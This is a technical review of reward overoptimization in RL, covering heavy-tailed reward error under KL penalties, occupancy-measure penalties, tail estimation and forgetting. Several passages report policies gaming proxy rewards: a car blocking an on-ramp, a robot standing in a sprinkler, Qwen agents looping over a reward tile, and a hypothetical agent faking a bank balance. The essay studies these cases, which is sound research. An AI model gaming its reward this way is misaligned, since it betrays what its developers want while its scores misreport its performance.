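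With a normally distributed reward, the square-root limit allows a gain of at most 0.2 standard deviations for 0.02 nats. The gain of 15 in the example is 17 standard deviations, which would take 150 nats under a normal distribution. Best-of-n also needs much more than 0.02 nats to reach this gain on the heavy-tailed reward, with n of about 1,800 and a KL of about 6.5 nats.

This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of an event can change. The probability of an extreme response has risen by only 0.001, well within the limit. The inequality does not limit the increase in expected reward here because the reward has no upper bound.

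Such a policy would be hard to detect by reading its output. Someone who read 100 responses from the policy in the first row would have about a 10% chance of seeing an extreme one. For the policy in the second row, they would need to read 10,000 responses to have the same chance. An earlier post on the result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL Penalty*, makes this point and distinguishes the effect from a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it has a good chance of seizing power. The rare responses here occur at random and don't require the policy to be aware of its situation.

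### From rewards to language models

Theorem 1 is about distributions of numbers, and Theorem 3 extends it to language models, which are rules for choosing tokens. To do this, Kwa and colleagues treat writing as a sequence of steps that each add one token to the text, and they assume that the reward depends only on the finished text.

The construction multiplies the probability of every response that scores above t by one factor and the probability of every other response by another, so responses with the same reward keep the same relative probabilities. By the chain rule from the data-processing argument, the KL between the response distributions then equals the KL between the reward distributions. By Theorem 1, we can make this KL as small as we like.

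A model could produce this distribution one token at a time, because any distribution over texts determines the probability of each next token given the tokens before it. The average KL per token is no larger than the total.

For these heavy-tailed rewards, the penalized objective has no optimum at any β. The normalizing sum Z in the formula for π_opt is infinite, and a policy can always raise its score by making even more extreme responses slightly more likely. A real model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards have a maximum, but the theorem is still relevant in practice if the rewards are heavy-tailed up to very large values.

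### What happens to the true reward

The true reward V behaves differently if it is light-tailed. By Theorem 2, a bounded KL then allows only a bounded gain in V, and the gain goes to zero as the KL does. This follows from the inequality behind the square-root limit, which caps the gain at β·K plus a second term, where K is the KL. The second term doesn't depend on the trained policy, and for a light-tailed V it shrinks to zero as β grows. So the cap is tiny if we first choose a β large enough to make the second term tiny, and K is then small enough to make β·K tiny too.

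Together, the theorems describe policies with a KL near zero, a very high proxy reward and a true reward no better than before. If V itself is heavy-tailed, a few disastrous responses could pull the average true reward down without limit at almost no KL.

A small KL therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss when the loss is heavy-tailed and unbounded. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a small KL stays about as good as the reference policy, but a high proxy reward may not mean that it has improved.

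### Light-tailed error is safe only if it is independent

According to Theorem 4, KL regularization works when V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. Under these conditions, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β decreases.

The paper's proof assumes part of its conclusion, but a short argument works for tails lighter than every exponential, such as those of a normal distribution. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Since the true reward V and the error X are independent, the second factor increases the KL but leaves V with the same distribution as if training had used V alone with the same β. Lowering β shifts more weight to the highest values of V, so its average keeps rising.

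Independent light-tailed errors therefore can't explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between the error and the true reward. Responses that the proxy greatly overrates may have features that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open models they tested.

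They show by example that dependence can do this even with light tails. Let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Outside that range there is no error. The proxy is right on average at every level of V, but only mediocre responses can score far above their true value.

If only responses with a proxy score above a threshold are kept, their average true reward is 0.74 at a threshold of 1 but 0.34 at a threshold of 3, because most of the responses left at the higher threshold are mediocre ones with a lucky error. So true reward can rise and then fall without any heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit for extreme thresholds, but the limit is 1, because responses near V = 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold. True reward still stops growing however high the proxy score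 goes.

### Keeping only the highest scores

Heavy-tailed error also causes problems for methods that don't use KL, as the theorems about selection show. Suppose a developer discards every response with a proxy score below t and raises t without limit. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error X is independent of the true reward V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the remaining responses returns to the reference policy's average. When the sum of two independent numbers is huge and one of them has a much heavier tail, the sum is almost always huge because of that one. A huge score is therefore evidence of a huge error and gives no information about V. If the error's tail falls fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, the average true reward instead grows without limit.

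*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studied the same kind of selection by measuring the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top-scoring options. When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation drops to exactly zero beyond a certain point, so further selection is useless but harmless. With a power-law error such as t^−3, whose tail probability is a fixed power of t, the correlation turns negative. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the goal rises, then drops back to its value with no selection.

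The negative correlation arises because, when a power-law error exceeds some level, its average excess is proportional to that level. A poor response needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, so it also exceeds the threshold by more on average. Among the responses that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that even when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive if the error follows a power law. Selecting the top 14% gives a KL of only about 2 nats. But if the goal also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation among the top options approaches 1, and selection works very well.

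When the error's distribution depends on the goal's value, the outcome can be far worse than catastrophic Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail for worse options. The highest scores therefore come from the worst options, and the average value of the goal falls to minus infinity as selection tightens.

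### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They could measure only the proxy reward, not its error, because the true reward is unknown. They argue that light-tailed proxy scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because a heavy tail in the error would otherwise have to be cancelled by a heavy tail in the true reward.

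In one test, both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. In another, Starling scored 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The researchers compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is. The estimator divides each of the highest scores by a cutoff just below them and averages the logarithms of the ratios. If the tail falls off as t^−a, the result settles near 1/a as the cutoff varies.

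The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked normally distributed. So did Starling's scores on Llama's responses, for which the Hill estimate never stabilized. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the Hill estimate was around 0.20 for the highest scores but fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the test on Llama's responses because nobody would use a random token generator as a reference policy.

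Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one it found scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but the log of its probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL of

0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. For the same KL, a policy could instead always give a response as good as the best one in about 630,000. To gain even one point of reward per nat, the sequence would have needed a score more than 1,300 points above average.

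The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out a response with an extremely high score. But it was a fairly strong search, and it found nothing close to what the theorem requires.

### How reliable are estimates of tails?

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a specific tail distribution or check whether such a fit was stable across thresholds. Zhou's experiments, which used toxicity scores rather than reward models, illustrate how much these checks can matter. Four open models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. A standard fit to the top 5% of scores suggested very heavy tails, with an index between 0.9 and 1.2 on the same 1/a scale. Such tails make little sense for a score that can't exceed 1, and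 the fit failed a statistical test for three of the models.

When Zhou converted the probabilities to log odds and looked at the top 1%, the index was between −0.18 and 0, which indicates a light tail. Small samples were also misleading. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Kwa and colleagues' samples of 16,000 and 30,000 are much larger than 2,000, but any conclusion about the far tail still involves extrapolation.

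Zhou's log-odds result also shows that two rewards can rank every response identically and still have different tails, because the weight of a tail depends on the scale used for the reward. Best-of-n would choose the same responses with either reward because it uses only the ranking, but RL with a KL penalty uses the numbers themselves and could behave very differently.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models appear roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore made a reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. At the 8th power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking doesn't change. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these rewards with GRPO and used a stronger reward model, not used in training,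 as the gold reward.

With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy drifted, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. The collapse was much clearer for the transformed rewards than for the original one. With penalties based on Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, which penalize large probability ratios more than KL does, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. The same pattern of rise and collapse appeared under the KL penalty when the policy learned to exploit weaknesses in a reward model whose scores had not been altered.

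These results support the idea that heavy tails make a KL penalty less effective, but they don't demonstrate catastrophic Goodhart. The gold reward rose before it fell, whereas the theorem concerns policies that barely leave the reference. Zhang and colleagues also used β = 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the extra stability may come from a stronger penalty.

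Their theory is more favorable to best-of-n. For tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1, best-of-n's gain in proxy reward grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). The theorem does not cover power laws such as t^−3, which have even heavier tails.

### Tails that differ between prompts

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated reward tails separately for each prompt. They sampled 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts, scored them with a reward model, and found tails ranging from light to heavy, but "heavy" has a different meaning here. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and model the probability of scoring within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ), so a large κ means that many responses score near the maximum. At κ = 10, 63% of responses are within 0.01 of it, while at κ = 0.1 only one in 10²⁰ is. Theorem 1 can't apply to any of these prompts because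 no reward can exceed 1, so the heavy estimates aren't evidence that some prompts are open to catastrophic Goodhart.

What the estimates do affect is how boldly to select among sampled responses. Hsu and colleagues weight each response by

(1 + (α − 1) · r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where r is its proxy reward and λ sets the strength of selection. As α approaches 1, this becomes exp(r/λ), the weighting that a KL penalty produces. At α = 2, it is 1 + r/λ, a much gentler weighting that corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence. Their method sets α for each prompt, close to 1 when top scores are rare and closer to 2 when they are common.

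They tested it on mathematics, multiple-choice and general instruction-following tasks with up to 1,024 samples per prompt. As the number of samples grew, best-of-n and the exponential weighting typically raised true reward at first and then lowered it. The linear weighting avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher true rewards than the linear one and mostly avoided the decline. The rewards in these tests had an upper limit, so overoptimization doesn't require heavy tails in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

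### Would training find such a policy?

The theorems prove that these policies exist, but not that RL would produce them. RL makes a response more likely only after sampling it. In the worked example, responses scoring above 10,000 have a probability of 10^−12. Ziegler and colleagues' runs sampled two million continuations, and that many samples would give about a two-in-a-million chance of seeing one such response. A policy could still reach these responses gradually if moderately overrated responses lead to more overrated ones, but it would then change in many other ways and its KL would probably rise. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL will grow together, in which case the true reward may grow too.

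They are more worried about training with a fixed KL budget, as when Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to hold KL near a target. Suppose a policy can either improve the quality of its ordinary responses or exploit the reward model in rare ones, and both use up KL. With a heavy-tailed error, the same amount of KL brings far more proxy reward when it goes toward more extreme exploits, so the optimal policy would use little or none of it to improve quality. This informal argument is about the optimal policy and, like the theorems, doesn't show that training would discover the exploits.

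### Limiting the reward

A bounded reward rules out the effect. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, a KL of 0.02 nats can raise the average by at most 0.2. In the worked example, if a developer clips the reward at 100, so that any higher score counts as 100, making the top-scoring responses more likely raises the average reward by about 0.3 at a KL of 0.02 nats, instead of 15. RL with verifiable rewards often has a bounded reward already, since a program that marks each answer right or wrong gives only two possible rewards.

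Clipping rewards does little harm when they only roughly approximate what the designers want. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Clipping is riskier when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in finance. A trading agent with clipped rewards would get the same reward for a ruinous loss as for a large one, so its training would give it no extra incentive to avoid ruin.

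Heavy-tailed errors are also most likely in such tasks. The post on RL with a KL penalty lists wealth, financial returns and sensor errors as heavy-tailed quantities, and notes that agents in simulated physics have exploited bugs to produce values thousands of times larger than normal. It gives the example of an agent that maximizes expected wealth by creating a tiny chance of hacking its bank account to display an astronomical balance. Such an agent could match its reference policy in almost every run, keeping the KL near zero, without making its owner any richer.

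## Long tasks in which similar actions lead to different outcomes

The bank-account agent would differ from its reference policy only in rare runs. In a task with many steps, a policy can also differ slightly at every step and reach a different outcome in most runs. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, and training raises this to 1%. The KL at each step is only 0.014 nats, but training raises the chance of making the mistake within 300 steps from 26% to 95%.

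Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore argue that a penalty should compare the situations two policies reach as well as the actions they take. They also replace KL with chi-squared divergence and prove that the resulting penalty can keep a policy from doing worse than its reference.

### Correlated proxies and hackable ones

One of their test environments is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as the proxy reward, which is sensible for ordinary human driving because higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained to maximize average speed learns to stop a car on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then flows freely and the average speed rises, while the drivers stuck on the ramp never arrive.

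Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reward correlated if its correlation with the true reward, ρ, is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere. If a learned reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then ρ is at least 1 − ε, so a model that is accurate there meets the definition.

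A correlated proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This standard is more lenient than overoptimization, which begins as soon as true reward falls from its peak. On the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, a policy would count as hacking only if its KL were more than four times the KL at which true reward peaks.

### Where a policy spends its time

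A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it visits:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a).

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. This is equivalent to a run stopping with probability 1 − γ after each step, and the occupancy measure is the distribution of the run's last state and action. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits them, so it depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure.

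Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate how occupancy measures differ from action probabilities with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy chooses insulin doses, the true reward measures the patient's health risk, and the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. One trained policy's doses were similar to the reference policy's but slightly smaller overall. The small differences accumulated until the patient's typical glucose level was far outside the healthy range. A penalty on action probabilities compares the doses that the two policies would give at the same glucose level, so it stayed small even though the occupancy measures, which include the glucose levels themselves, were very different.

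### The guarantee

The chi-squared divergence between two occupancy measures is

χ² = E_π( μ_π(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) − 1 ),

where E_π is now the average over the states and actions that the trained policy visits. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so chi-squared charges far more for large ratios. If a policy always does something that its reference does once in a thousand tries, the KL is 6.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 999. The first exploit in the earlier heavy-tailed example had a KL of only 0.02 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million.

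Let U be the proxy reward and V the true reward, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues is

E_π(V) ≥ (1/ρ) · ( E_π(U) − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ).

To prove it, consider W = U − ρV, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference policy, W has mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ². Its average under the trained policy is

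E_π(W) = Σ ( μ_π − μ_ref ) · W,

with the sum running over all states and actions. We can write each term as the product of (μ_π − μ_ref)/√μ_ref and √μ_ref · W. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of such products is at most the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together. The first sum of squares is χ² and the second is 1 − ρ², so E_π(W) ≤ √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). Substituting U − ρV for W and rearranging gives the theorem.

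Suppose ρ is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

Developers can apply the theorem by maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The reference policy makes the right-hand side of the theorem zero, so the best policy under this objective can't have a lower true reward than the reference. This guarantee can fail if developers overestimate ρ, which they rarely know because it depends on the true reward. Underestimating ρ is safe because it only makes the penalty heavier.

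For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves on the reference by both rewards, but no policy makes the theorem's lower bound on improvement positive. The bound also requires the trained policy to avoid states and actions that the reference policy never visits, even if they are better. The guaranteed gain is at most 0.5√χ² at ρ = 0.8 and only 0.15√χ² at ρ = 0.3, where the correlation is weak.

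Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived the lowest true reward that is consistent with a given correlation:

ρ · E_π(U) − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − E_π(U)²).

The improvement comes from subtracting E_π(U)² from χ², because the part of the policy's drift that raised the proxy can't also have lowered anything uncorrelated with the proxy. In the example with χ² = 1, the subtraction raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations.

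### Why a penalty on actions has no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a comparable guarantee. Their Theorem A.5 covers KL, chi-squared and every other divergence in the same family, averaged over steps and transformed by any increasing function. For each such penalty, there is an environment where some policy scores better than the reference on the penalized objective but has a lower true reward.

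The environment has four states. In the first two, the proxy and the true reward agree. The third has a high true reward and a low proxy reward, and the fourth has the reverse. The only choice is when to move from the third to the fourth, and this move is irreversible. The reference policy moves with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the trained policy moves with twice that probability.

With γ = 0.99 and a correlation of 0.5, the chance per step is 2% instead of 1%. The true reward falls by 0.083 standard deviations and the proxy rises by the same amount, while the average KL per step is 0.0003 nats. As γ approaches 1, the average KL goes to zero but the loss of true reward stays about the same.

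The total KL over a run, by contrast, is about 0.03 nats in this environment (with later steps discounted) however close γ is to 1. The final state and action of a randomly stopped run are a function of the whole run, so by the data-processing inequality the KL between occupancy measures can't exceed this total. If W is sub-Gaussian, the earlier square-root limit gives a bound of the same form as Theorem 5.1, with the total KL in place of χ². Theorem A.5 doesn't rule this out, because there the penalty is fixed before the length of the task is chosen. In a long task, a small total KL therefore still limits how much the distribution of states and actions the policy reaches can change, even though a small KL per step guarantees little. In the opening example, 0.014 nats per step adds up to about 1.3 nats by the time the agent has usually made its mistake.

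### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. Two were the traffic and glucose control tasks. The third was a pandemic simulator whose proxy reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. The fourth was a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and standing in the sprinkler makes every tomato look watered to the robot. The fifth was a chat task where a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward.

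They trained each combination of environment, penalty and coefficient with five random seeds. The table shows the median true reward at the best coefficient. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
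| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Reference policy, for comparison | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than its reference. In glucose control, penalties on actions prevented this but brought no improvement over the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 coefficients for the KL penalty on actions, and none beat the reference policy's true reward of −72.6. Applying KL to occupancy instead raised the true reward to −48.9, and switching from KL to chi-squared added only 1.3 more. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing states as well as actions. The choice of divergence mattered more in the tomato environment, where chi-squared on occupancy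 reached 9.17 and KL on occupancy reached 6.86.

Penalties on occupancy didn't always do better than penalties on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested versions that compare only the states visited. These did better than the state-action versions in the pandemic simulator, but in the traffic simulator the chi-squared one reached only −2.18, well below either penalty on actions. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that Laidlaw and colleagues also picked the best coefficient by true reward, which a developer who can't observe the true reward couldn't do.

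In the chat task, chi-squared scored 16.94 ± 0.07 and KL 16.81 ± 0.27, a small gap given the spread between seeds. But chi-squared worked with more coefficients, beating the reference policy with five of its nine, compared with two of nine for KL. When GPT-4o mini compared responses with the reference policy's, the five chi-squared policies had win rates of 52% to 54%. The KL policies had a median win rate of 51.5%, but one won only 12%.

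The KL penalty in this task was also an unusually weak baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues put the k3 estimator directly in the loss, as GRPO does, so the penalty's pull levelled off as a response became more likely, while their chi-squared term kept growing with the probability ratio. The experiment therefore doesn't show how chi-squared would compare with a correctly implemented KL penalty.

### Chat and agents

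The chat column has no separate results for occupancy because the two kinds of penalty are the same in single-turn chat, where the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The policy doesn't affect which prompt it gets, so the prompt's probability cancels from the ratio of occupancy measures, leaving π/π_ref. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two KLs also agree if each token counts as a separate action, provided the action KLs are summed over the response. The state is then the sequence of tokens written so far. Only one series of actions can produce that sequence, so its log probability is the sum of the actions' log probabilities.

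They expected the KL between occupancy measures to differ from the discounted sum of the action KLs once developers trained agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Whether this happens depends on what counts as a state. In the usual formal description, which *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) also uses, the state is the entire conversation so far, so each state determines every action that led to it. A tool may return random results, but their probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the KL. The two quantities are therefore still equal.

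The KL over actions and the KL over states can differ when the state is something outside the transcript, such as the files on a server, because many different transcripts can leave the server in the same condition. Suppose the reference policy deletes temporary files with any of a thousand equivalent commands, equally often, and the trained policy always uses one of them. The KL over actions is 6.9 nats, while the KL over the resulting files is zero. A penalty on the KL over files would therefore be zero for this harmless change, but it would rise if the agent began deleting backups. However, someone has to decide which parts of the world to include in the state, and the penalty doesn't count harm to anything else.

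### The cost of estimating occupancy

A language model can calculate the probability of its own next token, but no policy can directly calculate how often it will reach a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of occupancy measures with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell which of two policies a state and action came from. With perfect training, its output d is the logarithm of μ_π/μ_ref. Each round of training needs fresh runs from both the trained policy and the reference. The discriminator then learns from these runs, and the policy trains on the proxy reward minus

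(λ/√χ²) · exp(d).

The penalty depends exponentially on d, so an error of 1 in d changes it by a factor of about 2.7. Laidlaw and colleagues had to cap the penalty because training otherwise crashed with numerical errors. In glucose control, training with their largest coefficient for chi-squared divergence on state-action occupancy gave a true reward of −113.3, much worse than the reference policy's. An exact penalty that heavy should have kept the policy close to its reference, so there were probably errors in the estimate or in the training.

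Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original discriminator had too little training in each round. Policies still visited states and actions that the reference policy never reached, where the penalty should have been enormous. Training the discriminator for longer reduced these visits and improved the policies' worst-case rewards. In their error bound, halving the error takes about 16 times as many samples. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, their discriminators flagged no unvisited states, which they say may mean the networks failed to detect rare events.

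### When the reference policy is a poor guide

Even an exact occupancy penalty can block the behaviour that designers want, if that behaviour is far from the reference policy's. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this on four small gridworlds. For each of ten seeds, they trained a safe reference policy, a policy that exploits the flawed reward, and an intended policy that learned from the true reward. They then checked whether any coefficient on an occupancy penalty would make the intended policy score higher than the other two.

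Such a coefficient existed in 42 of 160 cases across two divergences and two ways of making the policies random. In a gridworld where flipping a switch makes worthless rocks look valuable, no such coefficient existed for any seed. This is compatible with Theorem 5.1, which guarantees only that the policy won't do worse than its reference. The test also compared just three policies, so a penalized objective might still favour some other improvement on the reference.

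*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides indirect evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to act in text versions of similar gridworlds, using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.01. In a boat race, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile to collect its reward. The 7-billion-parameter model's observed reward reached about 22, while its hidden true reward ended near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50. Çağatan and Zhao didn't vary the KL coefficient or try an occupancy penalty, so their results don't establish whether either would have helped.

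The same model had a true reward of about −23 before training. It had improved on its reference policy, so it wasn't hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. A stronger penalty of either kind would have held it closer to a model that could barely play. It explored too little and never tried a full lap. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by penalizing agents for returning to observations they have already seen in the same episode. That penalty also depends on the states an agent visits, but it pushes the agent towards new ones and involves no reference policy.

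Another option is to correct the reward itself. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a flawed proxy reward and learn a correction to it from human comparisons between runs of the trained policy and runs of a reference policy. The correction mainly lowers the reward for steps the proxy had overrated. The reference policy is used only for comparison, so it doesn't have to be good. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, their method needed far fewer comparisons to produce good policies than learning a reward from scratch.

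## Loss of earlier knowledge and skills

The harms described so far appeared on the task the policy was learning, but training can also weaken abilities the reward doesn't measure, such as translation or coding. KL divergence looks well suited to measuring this forgetting, because a policy that stays close to its reference should keep the reference's abilities. Whether it works depends largely on the prompts used to compute the divergence.

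### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) drew attention to this loss in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by training it on human demonstrations, then running PPO against a reward model. The KL penalty (β = 0.02) used the model trained on demonstrations as its reference. People preferred the resulting answers, but scores fell on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (common sense) and a French-to-English translation test. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax.

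They compared two remedies. One was a larger β. The other added a term to the objective,

γ · E_text log π(x),

which rewards the policy for giving high probability to samples x of GPT-3's pretraining text. According to the paper's appendix, a γ of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and a value of 27.8 worked well at every size up to 175 billion. It lowered the reward only slightly. Raising β a hundredfold, to 2.0, lowered the reward a lot and still did not fully restore either score. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference gave similar results. The pretraining mix wasn't a complete cure, since the final models still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

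The pretraining term also limits a KL divergence, since raising the average log probability of a body of text is equivalent to lowering the forward KL from that text's distribution to the policy. The two remedies therefore differ in the direction of the KL divergence, and they also cover very different text. The KL penalty applied only to prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI and the policy's responses to them, while the pretraining term covered a broad sample of GPT-3's original training data. Even a very strong penalty on customers' prompts did little to preserve skills that those prompts rarely used.

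### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) makes the strongest case for KL as a measure of forgetting. It found that KL measured only on the new task predicts how much a model forgets on other tasks.

The experiments compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model, OpenVLA, was trained to pick up a can in simulation. The RL runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. For SFT, the example answers in mathematics came from DeepSeek R1 and those in chemistry from GPT-4o.

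Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting in the language models with six benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, MMLU for knowledge, TruthfulQA for resistance to common misconceptions, IFEval for following instructions, and HumanEval for coding. For the robot, the old skill was opening and closing drawers. Because the trade-off depends on training settings, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared each method's best trade-offs.

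With RL, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, those scores fell, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a large loss on the old benchmarks. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

The proposed explanation is that many different policies solve a task equally well, and RL tends to find one close to where it started. Suppose the reference policy's answers are correct with probability p. For any policy π that is always correct,

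D(π ‖ π_ref) = log(1/p) + D(π ‖ π_ref given a correct answer).

The term log(1/p) is the minimum KL needed for perfect accuracy. If the reference is right 20% of the time, it is 1.6 nats. The other term is avoidable drift. It is zero if the policy keeps all the reference's correct answers in their old proportions, and it grows as those proportions change. RL reinforces correct answers that the model itself produced, so little in the training pushes the proportions to change much. SFT trains the model on correct answers from another source, which the model may hardly ever have given itself.

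Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to the solution with the smallest possible KL from the reference policy under two conditions. Each update must fit the policy to its own correct samples, with errors that have a finite sum, and the set of possible policies must have a particular geometric shape. They acknowledge that neural networks generally lack that shape. Small gradient steps also may not fit the samples closely enough. For example, if a policy applies a softmax to one adjustable score per answer, a gradient step raises the probability of the likelier of two correct answers faster. This changes their relative proportions, which the smallest-KL solution would preserve. The theorem therefore explains why RL tends toward low KL but doesn't guarantee that it reaches the minimum.

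### The oracle experiment

Training large models hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem, called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so every image has five correct answers. They first trained the network on both this task and FashionMNIST, where the task is to classify pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

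In the initial training, each image had five correct answers, the digits that shared its parity, and these appeared equally often. One version of SFT then taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. If the network had already learned the initial task perfectly, this would require a KL divergence of log 5, or about 1.6 nats, from the initial policy. Another version spread the answers over two digits of each parity, which would require only about 0.9 nats, although both versions teach a perfectly accurate policy.

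The two versions of SFT had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL, both versions and RL fell on the same curve. A quadratic function of KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models.

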